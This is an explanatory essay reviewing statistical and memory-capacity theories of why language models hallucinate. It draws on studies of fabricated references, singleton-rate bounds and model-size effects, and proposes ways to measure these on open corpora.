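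Since the bound is a theorem, even a precise violation would only show that the data did not meet the assumptions, for example because the model could infer some unseen facts, or that someone measured a quantity wrongly. It would be more useful for an experiment to measure how large Mis is in a modern model trained on natural text.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have answered this for a model pretrained on natural text. Uzunoglu and colleagues' discovery experiments report monofact rates, calibration error and hallucination together for models much larger than T5, but their calibration error is not Mis. Kalai and Vempala concede that Mis is difficult to compute, so a test that uses δ and facts in a fixed format, such as birthdays, seems more feasible.

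### Models whose training data is open to counting

A few developers publish their models' training corpora, so researchers can count how often something appears in them. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses entity frequencies from the Dolma corpus to study OLMo 2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, which shows that counting at this scale is practical. But the study counts mentions of entities rather than facts, and its models are instruction-tuned, so the bounds do not apply to them.

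*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often sequences of words from questions and answers appeared in the pretraining corpus of the RedPajama-INCITE models. More frequent sequences were associated with fewer hallucinations on average, but the counts added little to the information in the model's own probabilities. In one comparison, a classifier that predicts whether an answer is wrong improved from 77% to 78% accuracy when it also received the counts. Another classifier improved from 55% to 73% on a set of open-domain questions, though with wide margins of error.

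Many sequences of four or more words did not appear in the corpus, but a monofact rate has to be calculated from counts of facts, not counts of wordings. The study is also about which individual answers are wrong, whereas the bound concerns the overall error rate for a type of fact.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) comes closest to a null result. It examined how models, including GPT-5.2, assign standard codes to medical terms in a text. The models hallucinated codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation was extremely weak. The frequency of the particular wording had no significant correlation with hallucination (−0.006). However, these frequencies come from the test dataset, and a term that is rare there may be common in the models' training data. The result is evidence against using a test set's frequencies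 to predict hallucination, but it does not test whether hallucination is linked to facts seen once in training.

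## How much real hallucination the bounds explain

The bounds differ by type of fact. Kalai and Vempala expect a calibrated model to make up one-off events often, but they see no statistical reason for it to make up references to publications. Yet invented references are among the best-known failures of language models. A lower bound close to zero allows any error rate, so these errors don't contradict the theorem, but many of them must have causes that the bound doesn't cover.

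| Type of fact | Share of mentions seen only once | Errors the singleton bound requires | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ate what and where | Perhaps half | Many | Hardly measured |
| Birthdays of little-known people | High | Many | Frequent wrong dates |
| Capitals, Einstein's birthday | Close to zero | Almost none | Few errors |
| References to publications | Probably small | Few | Frequent inventions |
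| Sums, letter counts | Not relevant | None | Errors by some models, fewer with written reasoning |

The prediction about one-off events is the hardest to check. A tester needs a record of the right answer to mark a model's answer wrong, and facts with an accessible record tend to be recorded more than once. Public tests of factual knowledge therefore contain few of the facts to which the bounds apply most strongly. Invented biographies avoid this problem, but they don't show how often a commercial model makes up events.

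### Fabricated references

Kalai and Vempala argue that few references should appear only once in a large corpus, because there are far fewer articles than documents and authors want people to find their work. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. The main exceptions are papers so new that these mentions don't exist yet.

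Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields, looked up all 69,557 in three databases, and could not confirm 42% of them. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | References given | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 406 | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 6,023 | 2,448 | 28.9% |
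| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 5,393 | 2,712 | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 3,592 | 3,210 | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 3,885 | 56.8% |

These rates are slightly too high, because another model that Naser had search the web found that 8 of 75 unconfirmed references were real. GPT-5-mini had a low rate but also gave fewer references. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave almost twice as many real references as GPT-5-mini, and six times as many that the databases did not confirm.

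All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work, which fits the exception for new papers. The reported rates of 74% and 55% are puzzling because both are above the overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Missing facts can hardly explain the failures on seminal work, because those requests have many correct answers that appear repeatedly in the corpus.

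Such errors also reach published research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found references to nonexistent works in nearly 300 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

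Kalai and colleagues open their 2025 paper with a test in which they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three made up a title and gave a wrong year, and two also named the wrong university. An established researcher's dissertation probably appears in several places on the web. If so, the chatbots failed to recall a fact that was in their training data, and the singleton bound does not cover the error.

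### Requests unlike the training data

A low singleton rate for references means few forced errors only if users request papers in the same proportions as natural text mentions them. Most mentions are of well-known papers, but a user may want ten papers on a narrow topic. Naser cites a study of GPT-4o in which 6% of the references on major depressive disorder were made up, compared with 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

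The form of the request also matters. Naser put the same topics to the models in 3,030 prompts that did not ask for references, and found no formal references in the responses. He concludes that hallucinated references are induced by prompts and are not intrinsic to the models. The result shows that models rarely volunteer references, but the responses may have contained other falsehoods, which Naser did not count.

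Some tests also leave a model no way to abstain. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) required GPT-4.1 to return references as structured data without explanations, and acknowledges that this effectively ruled out "I don't know". Part of the measured rate of invented references therefore comes from the test's format.

### Facts seen many times but not recalled

Gaps in the corpus are probably not the only cause of invented references, because a model would then do well on any paper with a few dozen mentions. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* found that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word only when they had more than about 1,000 citations. A paper with 200 citations falls well short of that level, even though it is far from being a singleton. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a study of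 274,000 references generated by GPT-4o, of which 40 to 50% existed. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field.

Models can make errors even when citing heavily cited papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models recall the parts of a reference unevenly and sometimes merge two similar records. Titles and first authors were more accurate for papers with more citations (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50), but years were not (0.04). Singletons are also harder to count because a corpus may contain a paper's title hundreds of times but its full list of authors only rarely.

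Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, separated the effect of model size from that of exposure. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with known sizes, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in scores across models and topics:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

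where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a topic with 10,000 works, it gives a score of 0.12 to a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 to one with 405 billion. Making a model ten times as large has the same effect as increasing the number of works on the topic about 1,600-fold.

The effect of model size is the strongest evidence in these results against missing facts as the main cause. The singleton rate is a property of the corpus, so it cannot differ between two models trained on the same text, and Llama models of different sizes presumably share much of their training data. Yet the grading service could not verify 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 13% of those from the 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model's correct references were also to more obscure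 work, with a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the smaller model's.

The smallest models barely recalled anything. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine political science references, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

The study has weaknesses. S only approximates how often the training data mentions a topic, and it also reflects how many papers there are to remember. Larger models may differ from smaller ones in more than size. The lead author co-founded the service that graded the references, although the other authors checked its grades against human ratings and found 94% agreement.

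When a model's training data is public, researchers can measure more directly how often a fact appeared in it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo through six stages of its training. The probability of recalling a fact rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency in the corpus, with no sharp divide between seen and unseen facts. The relationship strengthened as training continued.

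*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model can also lose a fact during training, answering a question correctly at one point and wrongly after more data. Kalai and colleagues list the "reversal curse" among earlier explanations for hallucination. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A", even though the corpus contains the fact.

### Deriving hallucination from limited memory

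Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a cause of invented references, but did not develop the idea. Guo and Li (2026) later proved a version of it in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. Their model has seen a finite list of random facts and has to judge whether a claim is on it. Any claim not on the list counts as false, so the model only has to remember the list and never needs to guess about missing facts.

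A program with little memory might keep only a short code for each fact and accept any claim with a matching code. With 10 bits per fact, it can accept every true claim, but about one false claim in 1,024 will also match by chance. If there are a million falsehoods per fact, the program accepts nearly 1,000 falsehoods for every truth. Each extra bit per fact roughly halves that number.

Guo and Li prove that no method can do much better when facts are a tiny share of all possible claims. The model gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Write μ_K for the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N for the distribution on falsehoods. The memory needed per fact is then at least

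KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The more clearly the scores separate facts from falsehoods, the more memory this takes.

They then show that if errors incur a logarithmic loss, as in ordinary training, the best use of a fixed memory is to give every fact the same high score, give that same score to a fraction q of the falsehoods, and give zero to the rest. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. Raising the threshold for an answer cannot remove these hallucinations without also removing the facts, because both have the same score. Forgetting some of the facts, so that they score zero, would make the loss infinite.

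Guo and Li also conclude that removing all hallucinations takes unlimited memory unless the model rejects everything. This holds only as the number of falsehoods per fact grows without limit. With a million falsehoods per fact, about 21 bits per fact are enough to store the list of facts exactly.

Large models seem to have plenty of room to memorise references. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, in line with earlier work. At that rate, 100 million references at 200 bits each would need 10 billion parameters, and the largest model that Smith and colleagues tested has 1.6 trillion. Guo and Li reply that the memory available for one type of fact can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests, because training discourages pure memorisation and random facts compete for capacity with language and reasoning, which reduce the loss more. Kalai and Vempala similarly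 point out that a model has to store many other things.

Guo and Li trained tiny transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most false strings got scores near zero, but some got scores as high as the true ones, as the theory predicts. When training put more weight on accepting true strings, the transformers accepted many more false ones. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 book identifiers or random numbers. Its scores carried 14 to 22% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

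These models learned from labelled facts and falsehoods and only had to judge claims. A base model learns from text and has to generate it, and the theory doesn't predict how often it would generate the falsehoods it misclassifies as facts. The 2025 reduction could supply only a weak link between a shortage of memory and the rate of generated falsehoods. The shortage makes the classifier built from the model worse, but with 10 bits per fact, a classifier can wrongly accept as few as 0.1% of the falsehoods. The reduction then guarantees only that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 0.1%.

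The memory theory and the singleton bound nevertheless differ in what they predict.

| Change | Singleton bound | Memory theory |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus states every fact several times | No forced errors | Errors if memory is short |
| A larger model learns from the same corpus | Same forced errors at equal calibration | Fewer errors |
| The model abstains when its confidence is low | Can remove every error | Withholds true facts as well |
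| The model can search its own training corpus | No help with missing facts | Removes the shortage of memory |

The results on references fit the memory theory better, since recall improves with model size and remains poor even for papers with many mentions. The singleton bound clearly applies to a stranger's birthday that is not in the corpus, because more memory would not help.

### Applying the bound to a real model

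To calculate a bound for a real model, one needs the singleton rate for a type of fact in its training corpus and the model's miscalibration over meanings. Kalai and Vempala's singleton rate of a half for meals and Kalai and colleagues' rate of 20% for birthdays are illustrations, and neither paper estimates a rate from real text. The main papers on the bounds do not cite an estimate for a large open corpus, though one may exist.

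The singleton rate looks feasible to measure. A researcher could draw 1,000 birthday statements at random from an open corpus and search the rest of the corpus for another mention of each birthday. The share of statements with no other mention is the Good–Turing estimate for birthday statements. If that share were 20%, the sampling error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

Existing tools can search a pretraining corpus for repeated text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts copies of texts with infini-gram, an index that covers the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 and answers a query in about 30 milliseconds. It finds only exact matches, so it misses copies that differ by even a quotation mark. This undercounting would make the singleton rate too high unless the researcher searched for many wordings. The index also omits data from the short final stage of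 OLMo 2's pretraining. A failed query looks the same as a count of zero, so each batch of searches has to begin with a sentence known to be in the corpus.

For the miscalibration, the researcher could estimate δ on birthday statements in a fixed format, which requires access to the base model.

### Why a chatbot's error rate does not test the bound

Most published error rates are for chatbots after post-training, which may have made them abstain more often. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination gives an example from SimpleQA.

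| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini were right about equally often, but o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. Suppose the singleton rate for such questions were 50%. Leaving out the small correction terms, the bound would then require a δ of at least 0.24 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and allow a δ of zero for o4-mini. Both results are compatible with the theorem. Error rates alone can't refute or confirm it, because a model with few errors may be miscalibrated, and a model with many may have weak recall, face unfamiliar questions or tend to guess.

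The results for models from 2026 are even less suited to this purpose. Smith and colleagues scored DeepSeek V4 Pro's references at 0.85, and those of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 between 0.76 and 0.81. Newer flagship models have since appeared. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion.

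These scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The prompt required ten references and no commentary, and only one model, GPT-5 Nano, refused a topic outright. Asking for ten papers on a subject that has 32 is also a hard test, because the model has to recall almost a third of them.

### The dispute over the statistical account

Kalai and colleagues write that "Hallucinations need not be mysterious" and attribute them to statistical pressure in pretraining and to tests that reward guessing. Guo and Li accept that a model can only guess about random facts it has never seen, but they think this leaves too much unexplained. Models that are free to abstain still make confident false claims and also refuse questions they could answer. Guo and Li take this combination as a sign of limited memory.

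Kalai and colleagues could attribute the confident falsehoods to training that rewards guessing. Penalizing wrong answers did improve the scores of He and colleagues' models on obscure facts, but the models still did no better than if they had always abstained. Rewards evidently matter, but so does something else, and limited memory is a plausible candidate because these models were small.

The 2025 framework can accommodate this objection, because a model without enough memory would count as a "poor model". But the label doesn't predict how many errors such a model will make.

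Other researchers consider the statistical account too optimistic. Banerjee and colleagues titled a 2024 paper *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, and Xu and colleagues argued the same year that hallucination is an inherent limitation. Both papers rely on limits to what any computer program can compute. Kalai and colleagues reply with their database-and-calculator system, which is a counterexample to "always" but provides little evidence about general chatbots.

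Kalai and Vempala write that they study only one statistical source of hallucination, which is a narrower claim than many summaries of their work make. They also suggest reducing invented references by letting the model consult a database built only from its own training data. This remedy could also serve as a test. If the model then stops inventing references, the papers were in its training data and it had failed to recall them. Any references it still invents despite a reliable search would suggest that the papers are missing from the training data, or that the model guesses when the search finds nothing.
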